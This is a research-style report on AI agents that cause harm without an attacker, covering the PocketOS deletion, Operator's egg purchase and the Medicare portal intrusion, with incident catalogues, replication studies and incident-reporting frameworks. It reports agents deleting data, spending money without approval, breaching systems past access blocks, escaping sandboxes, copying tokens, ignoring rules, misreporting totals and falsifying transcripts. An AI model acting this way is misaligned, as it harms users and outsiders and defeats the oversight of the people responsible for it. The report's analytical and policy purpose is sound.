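# AI Agents That Cause Harm Without an Attacker: Whether Security Incident Rules Can Record Them

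## What an agent incident without an attacker is: three example events

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that chooses which tools to use for a task and decides each next step based on what they return. A tool is anything that lets the program affect something outside itself, such as a command line, a web browser, a payment service or an email account. An agent incident without an attacker is an event in which the agent's own action causes harm and no adversary directed the agent, deceived it or tampered with it. In such incidents, agents have deleted companies' databases, spent their users' money and entered other organisations' computer systems. Most harmful agent incidents appear to involve no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied 72 agent incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker behind 62 of them.

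Whether anyone must report such an event, and to whom, depends on how a rule defines what it covers. Definitions can differ on who must be harmed, what kind of harm counts and whether someone must have caused it on purpose. Three real events that differ in these respects are useful for testing the definitions: a deletion at the software company PocketOS, a grocery order that nobody approved, and an intrusion into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

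### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which those businesses depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

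The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Nine seconds later, the production data was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

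Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether Railway could recover any data. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes a 30-hour outage in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). That description is slightly imprecise, because by the time Crane wrote, PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup, and its customers lacked all data added since. On the Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, while Crane rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. A rule that counts hours of interruption would therefore measure something different here from one that counts lost records.

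The data came back on the Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. He added that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Both companies' accounts agree on the point that matters most here, which is that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

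When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a text listing the rules it had broken, and the press gave this "confession" a lot of attention. The text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation after the fact. Because agents misreport their own actions, Wang and colleagues used ordinary code to decide whether harm had occurred in their experiments. Crane does confirm that the rule against destructive commands matched both Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules, so the evidence for that rule does not depend on the confession.

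### The egg purchase

The next case involved $31.43 and an OpenAI agent called Operator, which the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tested in February 2025. (In this report, lowercase "operator" means the organisation that runs an agent.) According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent uses a web browser by viewing screenshots of the page and acting with a mouse and keyboard.

*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes how Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery services, without considering that those accounts held his saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved to Instacart instead, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his card app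 alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip and priority, delivery, service and bag fees. It then misreported the total as $19.68.

OpenAI said in its launch announcement, which Futurism quoted at the time, that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, so nobody disputes the essential facts.

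The customer had not agreed to buy, but Instacart received an ordinary order from a logged-in customer with a valid card. Nothing else went wrong, as no data disappeared and no computer stopped working. The case matters despite the small amount because the same failure could happen with a purchase a thousand times larger.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian event took place on 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in Canberra (some records give 18 June, the date in California at the time). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government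 agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

There the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, get a list of files, and create a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, but Australian officials also knew of no access to personal Medicare information, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. According to the same page, the agent got past repeated access blocks, which makes it hard to see the entry as accidental.

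Nobody in Australia noticed the access. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. This was some weeks after OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, in an intrusion that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicised in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the matter public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

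This event belongs with the other two because, as far as the public record shows, nobody wanted the agent to break in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and from the portal's side it would have looked like any other intrusion, in which somebody exploits a flaw and reads files. But the agent's task was research, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the access in internal training and evaluation and describes it as unauthorised. A rule that requires only an act of intrusion will cover the event, but one that also requires the intruder's intent may not.

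### Who bears the harm and who knows of it

All such cases involve three roles. The developer is the company that makes the model, the operator is the organisation that runs the agent, and the user is the person who gives it a task. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic was the developer and PocketOS was the operator. The lost data belonged to PocketOS and, through it, to its customers. Cursor's maker, which built the product around the model, fits none of the three roles neatly. In the egg purchase, OpenAI was both developer and operator, and the user lost money. In the Medicare case, OpenAI filled all three roles, and the agent harmed an outsider that had not chosen to use it.

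This affects who can report an incident. Crane knew of the deletion almost at once, and Fowler got a card alert within minutes. Services Australia learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI told it, so a reporting duty on the victim alone would have produced no report before September.

### Credential and authority

A credential is what technically lets an agent act, such as a password, a token, a logged-in browser session or a saved card. Authority is permission to take a particular action. The difference seldom matters in an office, because an employee who holds a storeroom key usually knows what it is for, but it often matters with agents.

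The PocketOS token was genuine, so Railway's system accepted the agent's request as it would have accepted one from an engineer's script. The agent had a credential but no authority. Operator had Fowler's logins and, through them, his card, but it was authorised only to search and perhaps to fill a basket. The Medicare agent had neither a credential nor authority. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Medicare incident as an experiment in which the browser held a saved sign-in, and agents on five current models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. The result is evidence of how agents treat an available login, but it is weaker evidence about the real incident, in which the agent had no login and exploited a flaw in the server.

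How many of the three events qualify therefore depends on the meaning of "unauthorised", a common word in rules about computers. Only the Medicare access qualifies if it means "without a valid credential", but all three events do if it means "without permission for this action".

### Secrecy, correctness and access

Information security conventionally protects three properties of data and systems: confidentiality (only those who should see the data do), integrity (the data are correct and nobody has improperly altered them) and availability (the data and systems are there when needed). A cybersecurity incident is roughly an event that harms at least one of these properties, though the wording differs between laws and standards.

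The PocketOS deletion harmed availability. It arguably also harmed integrity, because the restored database was out of date and lacked the accounts of newer customers, whom Stripe, the payment company, kept billing. In the Medicare case, the agent breached confidentiality by reading non-public files and slightly breached integrity by writing one small file of its own.

The egg purchase is hard to classify because Fowler lost $31.43 even though all three properties seem to have been preserved. Nobody saw data that they should not have seen, and every system stayed up. One could argue that an order no customer placed is a false entry in Instacart's records, and so a failure of integrity, but this seems strained because the records correctly showed what had come from Fowler's account.

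None of these properties involves an attacker. A good deal of security work nevertheless deals with attacks on agents, especially prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads and the agent follows them. Willison (2025) described a prompt injection against Operator, in which text planted on a web page led the agent to leak a private email address. To the user, the result can look much like the egg purchase, since in both cases the agent does something the user didn't ask for. But no attacker was behind Fowler's egg purchase, so a filter that searches for planted instructions would have found none.

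### Incident, vulnerability and near miss

A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm. An incident is an event in which something goes wrong, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. At PocketOS, the weaknesses included a token with far more power than its purpose required and a deletion command that took effect immediately. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the older route that the agent used did not. If the 48-hour delay had applied there too, the same request would have been a near miss, and probably nobody outside the company would have heard of it. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

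The Medicare case shows how the choice of label can affect the handling of an event. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. According to Information Age, staff first saw the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. They then spent several days checking that the weakness was real, which is a sensible response to a vulnerability report. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not learn for nine days that an agent had already used the weakness to get in. Although the email contained the facts of an intrusion, the agency initially treated it as a report of a flaw. The documents do not establish that different wording would have led to a faster response.

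Australia's government has since announced an AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks, Stanciuc (2026) reported in November in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. As described, the duty would cover the access to the Medicare portal but not the PocketOS deletion or the egg purchase. All three events are in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, but submitting is voluntary. An official record exists because a rule required or invited a report to a body responsible for acting on it. Which official record, if any, would each of these events enter?

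## How common these incidents are and what causes them

Nobody has measured how often AI agents cause harm without an attacker. Calculating a rate would require a count of all the tasks agents perform, including those that go well, and no public source has one. The public evidence consists of catalogues of reported incidents, experiments that re-create some of them, one developer's tests of its own models, and surveys of companies. These sources show that incidents without an attacker make up a large share of the reported harm from agents, though the catalogues differ on whether they account for most of it. The causes are usually ordinary, such as a command run on the wrong database.

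### What the catalogues contain

Wang and colleagues counted incidents and tested their causes in a project called ROGUE-AI. Their AI agents searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent checked each report against the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem. This left 244 verified incidents, some of which needed corrections. Of these, 199 were eligible for replication, meaning that an action chosen by the agent in the incident had caused the harm and that the researchers could re-create the event without training a model.

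In 72 of the 199 incidents, somebody suffered real harm. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product, 28 come from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns from threat reports. All 62 incidents without an attacker are among the 72 with real harm and make up 86% of them. Only 2 of the 72 were prompt injections. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. Data disclosure and breaches of containment, in which an agent gets out of the environment meant to confine it, accounted for 10 cases each.

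Across all 199 incidents, the number without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while the number with one rose from 50 to 59. The share without an attacker went from about a fifth to more than half. More people were probably using agents in 2026, and journalists may have become more interested in such stories, so the increase does not show that agents became more likely to make mistakes.

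A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), contains 487 records of events and demonstrated weaknesses disclosed since 2022. In 81 of them, an agent built on generative AI acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of those 81, 44 were attacks in the wild and 34 had no adversary. The share without an adversary, 42%, is about half the share in ROGUE-AI.

Part of the gap is probably because the catalogues include different kinds of cases. Wang and colleagues exclude cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, whereas the registry has a category for misuse. The registry also covers earlier years. The claim that most harmful agent incidents have no attacker is therefore well supported for agents whose owners meant no harm, but less so for agents in general. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against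 treating any of their counts as a rate.

Both catalogues depend on somebody publishing an account that the researchers can find. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used a source closer to everyday use, the public GitHub pages where programmers report problems with coding models and tools. They collected 16,586 reports, narrowed them down with three language models, and had people read the remaining 789. The readers confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them high or critical. Data loss occurred in 170 failures and a security breach in 101.

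Al Hasan and Biswas studied only harm during ordinary use, so their numbers cannot be used to compare accidents with attacks. The accidents they studied can be mundane. One developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies without warning the developer, who noticed six months later when a bill arrived for $2,400 instead of roughly $30. Few newspapers would cover such a loss, so catalogues that rely on news and company statements probably miss many like it.

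### How ROGUE-AI tests a cause

Incident reports usually include a claimed cause, such as a shared database or a password left in a file. Wang and colleagues test these causal claims by rebuilding the situation offline, with invented data, in two versions. The incident version contains the suspected hazard, and the matched control is meant to be the same except that it lacks the hazard. AI models attempt the task several times in each version, and ordinary code checks the result to decide whether the harm occurred. Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents.

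For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

τ = Pr(harm | do(hazard)) − Pr(harm | do(no hazard))

The first term is the probability of harm with the hazard present, and the second is the probability without it. The "do" means that the researchers added or removed the hazard themselves. Comparing past incidents with and without the hazard would give weaker evidence, because those incidents would also differ in many other ways. To estimate τ, the researchers subtract the share of control sessions that ended in harm from the share of incident sessions that did. If an agent causes harm just as often without the hazard, τ is zero and the hazard blamed in the report is not the cause, at least for that model.

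For the comparison to be valid, a reckless script must be able to cause the harm in the incident version, since otherwise every model would pass, and the same script must cause no harm in the control.

### The Replit deletion, worked through

The researchers' main example is an incident from July 2025. Replit, a platform where people build software with an AI agent, was hosting a project for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The user had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the production database, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the report that Wang and colleagues tested, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

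In the replication, a code freeze is in force and the user reports that a search function is broken. According to a text file in the project, testing and production share a database. The project's automated tests begin by re-creating a table in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same command does no damage.

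Across the five models tested, the agents wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The pooled estimate is therefore

τ ≈ 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

This supports the report's claim that the shared database was to blame, but the average combines very different results from different models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated incident sessions or in 30 control sessions, so its estimate is zero. The researchers also tested two products that programmers use, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, in three incident sessions each. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and no records were lost. The same Claude model had wiped the records in one of three sessions in the researchers' own, simpler program.

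The replication may also be milder than the original event. Its agent destroys data as a side effect of a routine test, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas describe the Replit agent as having run unauthorised commands. The experiment shows that a shared database can lead to this kind of loss, but not that the loss at SaaStr happened the same way.

### How often current models repeat the harm

Across 108 replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna had the lowest rate, with harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions, which gives a τ of about 0.18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rate. These rates come from situations that had already gone wrong at least once, so they don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use.

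Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, but that figure includes follow-up runs with older or weaker models and changed set-ups. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 replications, or 53%. When the researchers investigated the other 51, older or weaker models repeated the harm in 23, which suggests that current models have stopped making those mistakes. Another 16 reproduced after changes to the set-up, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product, and 12 never did. Those 12 reports may still be accurate, because most leave out the conversation before the harmful step.

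Newer models may cause harm less often. On 63 of the replications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. The comparison leaves out 45 replications, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

Harm depended much more on the situation than on which of the five models was used. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between models. The program around the model can also matter. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, reports that the same models behaved very differently in different agent programs.

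One mistake did carry over to the shipped products. Apple's iCloud can move a file to the cloud and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. Anthropic's Cowork agent, asked to reorganise documents, copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code both made the same mistake in all three of their sessions. They caused no harm in nine other replications of destructive actions, although they ran without approval prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer makes the placeholder mistake.

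### Four ordinary causes

Wang and colleagues assigned each incident one root cause, choosing the one closest to the agent's decision. Language models did most of the labelling, so small differences between the category counts mean little. Four causes account for 61 of the 72 incidents with real harm.

| Root cause | Incidents with real harm (of 72) | Harm in replications, lowest to highest of five models |
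|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | 17–21% |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | 29–44% |
| Goal overreach | 10 | 21–45% |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | 0–30% |

**Wrong target** means the agent took roughly the right kind of action on the wrong object. At DataTalks.Club, Claude Code took down the live system by running a command that removes cloud infrastructure. The replication of this event gives the agent an outdated file describing which resources exist. The category also covers wrong amounts and units. An agent managing a cryptocurrency wallet tried to send a small sum but transferred tokens that Wang and colleagues value at $441,000.

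**Unchecked authority** covers high-impact actions for which a human process would have required confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions. In one case, coding agents used employees' accounts to publish internal screenshots in public repositories. The egg purchase seems to fit here too, since the agent had a working card and nothing stopped it from placing the order. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of real cases from public sources, includes a coding agent that had to create a demonstration account and ran into the limits of the free plan. The agent used stored credentials to write a paid subscription directly into the production database, although nobody had asked it to upgrade the account.

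**Goal overreach** means that an agent went beyond the limits of its task to pursue it. The best-known case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. Some agents had impossible tasks and looked for help outside the sandboxes meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that one of them had opened, and 700 joined the attack.

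Wang and colleagues could not rebuild the escape, so they tested the step before it. They ran 70 agents and gave half of them a task they could not finish because the key they needed had gone to another agent. When a configuration file mentioned a message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for their key. When the file mentioned a read-only archive instead, none posted. In a larger run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway.

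**Instruction disregard** means breaking an explicit rule from the user or owner, such as Replit's code freeze. An agent can also break a rule because it has lost the instruction. A personal assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw was told only to suggest which emails to delete. During a long session, it condensed its record of the conversation to save space, dropped that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. In replications of this category, neither of the two GPT-5.6 models caused harm, while the other three models did in 23% to 30% of sessions.

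The categories overlap. The PocketOS agent broke a written rule, went beyond its task and used a token with far too much power, so one could defend classifying the incident under any of the three.

To find out why agents took the harmful step, the researchers changed one thing at a time in the replications that each model had repeated most. The models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions without any change, and in 67% to 80% when the user's message repeated the rule. A note after each tool output that named both the hazard and its consequence (for example, that the tests would erase the production database) reduced harm much more. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and each of the other four models did so in at most 62%.

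Agents often seem not to connect what they are about to do with what will happen. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, yet in none of the 164 did it name the hazard before acting. Ignorance explains only part of the harm. The researchers went back to the harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one element and let the model choose again. In 42 of these sessions, the model kept taking the step even with a warning directly in front of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of the 42.

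### Why research finds attacks and practice finds accidents

ROGUE-AI catalogues 89 demonstrations on shipped products, of which 88 involve an adversary and 76 are prompt injections. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 87 of the 92 failures without an adversary led to real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations.

Much of this follows from how security research works. A researcher who demonstrates a weakness plays the attacker, so the demonstration always includes one. The researcher can choose the target, repeat the attack until it works and report it to a company with a process for receiving such reports. An accident happens during an ordinary task, through a hazard nobody had noticed, and usually becomes public only after somebody has lost something. The academic literature has the same bias. Al Hasan and Biswas found destructive operations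 in 134 of their confirmed failures but in none of the 185 research papers they reviewed.

Published attacks also work less well on current models than you might expect from the number of demonstrations. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions that replicated prompt injections on shipped products. Across all replications of untrusted instructions, the category that includes prompt injection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm, but it caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm at almost the same rate in both cases, 28% with untrusted instructions and 29% without an attacker.

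Attacks still cause harm. Malicious tools and add-ons that the user had installed caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, more than any other cause. When Wang and colleagues pooled every kind of attack, three of the five models did slightly or clearly worse with an attacker than without one.

Defences against prompt injection try to keep an agent from obeying text from untrusted sources. One method marks such text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. The Replit replication contains no untrusted text for this method to mark. The user wrote the task, the project's owners wrote the tests, and the destructive command is the normal way to check a repair.

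Other defences do not depend on finding an attacker. When a simulated user had to confirm important actions, none of the five models caused harm. GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234), although the tasks were not all the same. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation. Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping production credentials where an agent cannot use them, which would have removed the hazard in several of these incidents.

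### A developer's measurements of its own models

AI companies can see far more agent sessions than outside researchers can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of how the company's staff use coding agents. OpenAI took the openings of real internal sessions, let two models continue them, and had a monitoring system grade the final turn for severity. Severity level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, reached this level more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low.

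One of its examples closely resembles the wrong-target incidents. A user authorised the agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. In another case, a job could not read its cloud files, so the agent searched hidden folders for access tokens and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to search for or copy the tokens.

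OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the agent's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. The agent treats having a credential as having the authority to use it.

A separate test placed a user's data in the way of a task and checked whether the model overwrote it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored 0.44 for completing the task correctly while preserving the data. The company also tested whether models ask before making a financial transaction, the step that Operator skipped with the eggs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00.

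These tests are better evidence of the direction of change than of harm to customers. OpenAI cautions that its employees use the models differently from the public, and it suspects that their frequent use of the highest reasoning settings makes the model more persistent. After the release, though, some users said GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and production data, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

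The trend has since reversed, at least in OpenAI's own tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found the newer model significantly less likely to take destructive actions, which it says include data loss and unauthorised transactions.

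### Surveys and vendors' figures

Surveys could capture incidents that companies never make public. The best known is *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that promotes secure cloud computing. It found that 65% of organisations had experienced at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Respondents named data exposure (61%) and operational disruption (43%) among the effects.

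The published findings do not separate attacks from accidents, so the 65% is not an estimate of incidents without an attacker. The closest figure is the 41% that reported unintended actions in business processes, which the news site Claw Times relayed from Infosecurity Magazine. Even that figure could include cases where an attacker had deceived the agent.

The survey also calls for some caution because Token Security, which sells tools for controlling AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, as the Cloud Security Alliance disclosed. The survey collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Another Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Zenity, found that 47% of organisations had had an agent security incident. It also found that 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, according to Zenity's *More Than Half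 of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*. The 53% figure is more relevant here, but an agent can exceed its permissions without harming anyone.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product for guarding agents, so it has an interest in a high number. Adding its total to the catalogues' counts would probably count the same well-known events more than once.

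Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicted that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal violations of company policy rather than malicious attacks, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. This figure isn't directly comparable to ROGUE-AI's 86%, because Porter's category includes employees who share too much information or use AI in ways their employer forbids, as well as agents that go wrong by themselves.

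## How investigators establish that no attacker was involved

An investigator may be able to show that an attacker caused an incident by finding a single planted instruction that the agent followed. Ruling out an attacker takes longer, because the investigator has to check everything that could have directed the agent, and any gap in the logs leaves the question open. Reporting deadlines rarely allow enough time for this. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach after they become aware of it. An organisation that meets the deadline will often have to describe what happened before it knows the cause.

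### What has to be ruled out

The investigator can start with the person who gave the agent its task. The prompts show whether the user asked for the harmful action, and login records help show whether the account's owner wrote those prompts. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or operator, shows which rules applied. If one agent passed work to another, the investigator has to trace the task back to whoever first assigned it.

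To check for injected instructions, investigators go through everything the agent read, including web pages, emails, files and tool output. Any planted text they find may not have caused the harm, because agents often ignore it. When Wang and colleagues replicated prompt injections against shipped products, the planted text reached the model in 108 of 166 logged sessions but almost never led to harm. To test whether such text contributed to the harm in sessions where harm did occur, they removed it and reran the harmful step. Removing an attacker's text at least halved the rate of harm in 13 of 208 sessions. In 21 others, removing text from a third party who was not an attacker had the same effect. A colleague's outdated note could mislead an agent much as planted text does, so investigators also have to find out who wrote the text and why.

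An attacker can also change a tool after the user has approved it. Comparing hashes can reveal such a change. A hash is a short code computed from the tool's description, and it changes whenever the description does. In a replication of such an attack, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it depended on the hash. An investigator can compare hashes after an incident if somebody saved the approved version.

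Some agents carry notes from one session to the next, and an attacker may have planted something in those notes weeks earlier. Investigators can rule this out only if they have a record of every change. The same record would reveal accidental changes, such as when the OpenClaw assistant lost its instruction to suggest deletions but not make them.

A stolen credential can make an outsider's action look like the agent's. To rule this out, an investigator can match the requests a service received against the agent's tool calls. A request with no matching call suggests that someone else used the credential. In the PocketOS case, a valid token in Railway's records would not have identified the sender, so the link to the agent depended on its session record.

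A person may also have run the harmful command, approved it without reading it, or given the agent access it should not have had. Wang and colleagues cite conflicting accounts of an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Journalists blamed an AI coding tool that had decided to delete and re-create an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both accounts could be partly right, because the tool could delete the environment only if its access allowed it to.

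### Matching causes to logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for this work. The framework draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes rather than a single mistake, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

System factors come from the agent's development and include its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the situation and include ambiguous requests, tools with excessive access and misleading web pages.

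Cognitive errors are faults in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts during a task. An agent adding payments to a website, for example, might overlook existing code, fail to realise that subscriptions need repeat billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. The term describes visible behaviour and does not imply that agents think as people do.

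The framework groups attacks with innocent faults of the same kind. A prompt injection is a contextual factor, and poisoned training data is a system factor. This makes the framework useful early on, because an investigator can start collecting evidence before deciding whether there was an attacker.

Each group needs different records:

- **System factors:** system prompts, scaffolding logs, and documentation of the system and its changes.
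- **Contextual factors:** the user's prompts, the outside information the agent received, and details of its tools.
- **Cognitive errors:** the agent's responses, actions and reasoning traces, which are the text it writes while working through a task. These records help with the other two groups as well.

Reasoning traces need care, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

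Tool records would have helped explain the egg purchase. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how an agent got access to a tool and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They note that OpenAI was well placed to keep such records because Operator used its own browser rather than the user's.

Public information rarely shows why an agent acted as it did. One case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. The public advisories describe the attack but do not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

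Records can also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under some customers' agreements, it stored nothing by default. An agent can make a mistake without the user violating any policy, so evidence of accidents would probably be deleted sooner than evidence of misuse. Services Australia heard about the Medicare access after 83 days, by which time a 30-day log would have been deleted.

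### Reporting fields written for compromised agents

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on contributions from 23 experts to list what a report should contain when somebody has compromised an agent. Compared with Ezell and colleagues' framework, the list adds the agent's reads and writes to memory, the delegation of work and limits of trust between components, and communication among agents.

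Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that their description of the agent could also serve for incidents that the AI itself caused, but they do not work through the fields for that purpose. Most of them turn out to be useful in both situations:

| Reporting field | Use if somebody compromised the agent | Use if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | Finding where the agent began to follow planted text | Finding what the user asked for and what the agent overlooked |
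| Origin of the data read | Tracing planted text to its source | Identifying an outdated or misleading file |
| Data reads and writes, including memory | Detecting tampering | Detecting a lost instruction |
| Autonomy, as designed and as exercised | Checking whether the attack avoided human approval | Checking whether a person approved the harmful step |
| Tools available and used | Identifying a malicious or altered tool | Identifying a wrong target or amount |
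| Identity, tokens and delegation | Detecting a stolen credential or a malicious delegate | Establishing whose access the agent used |
| Messages between agents | Following malicious instructions from agent to agent | Checking whether agents directed one another |

The list has no separate field for authority, so an investigator would have to infer it from the messages and from the autonomy the design allowed. When there is no attacker, authority is often the main question, as it was at PocketOS and in the egg purchase.

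Collecting all this information creates risks because full logs can contain personal data, trade secrets and working tokens. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a company should keep and what it should disclose. They point out that the EU AI Act, which requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that an agent may alter logs if someone has compromised it or programmed it to do so. Agents can also alter logs without an attacker, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they falsified parts of their own transcripts.

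### How far to trust a first account

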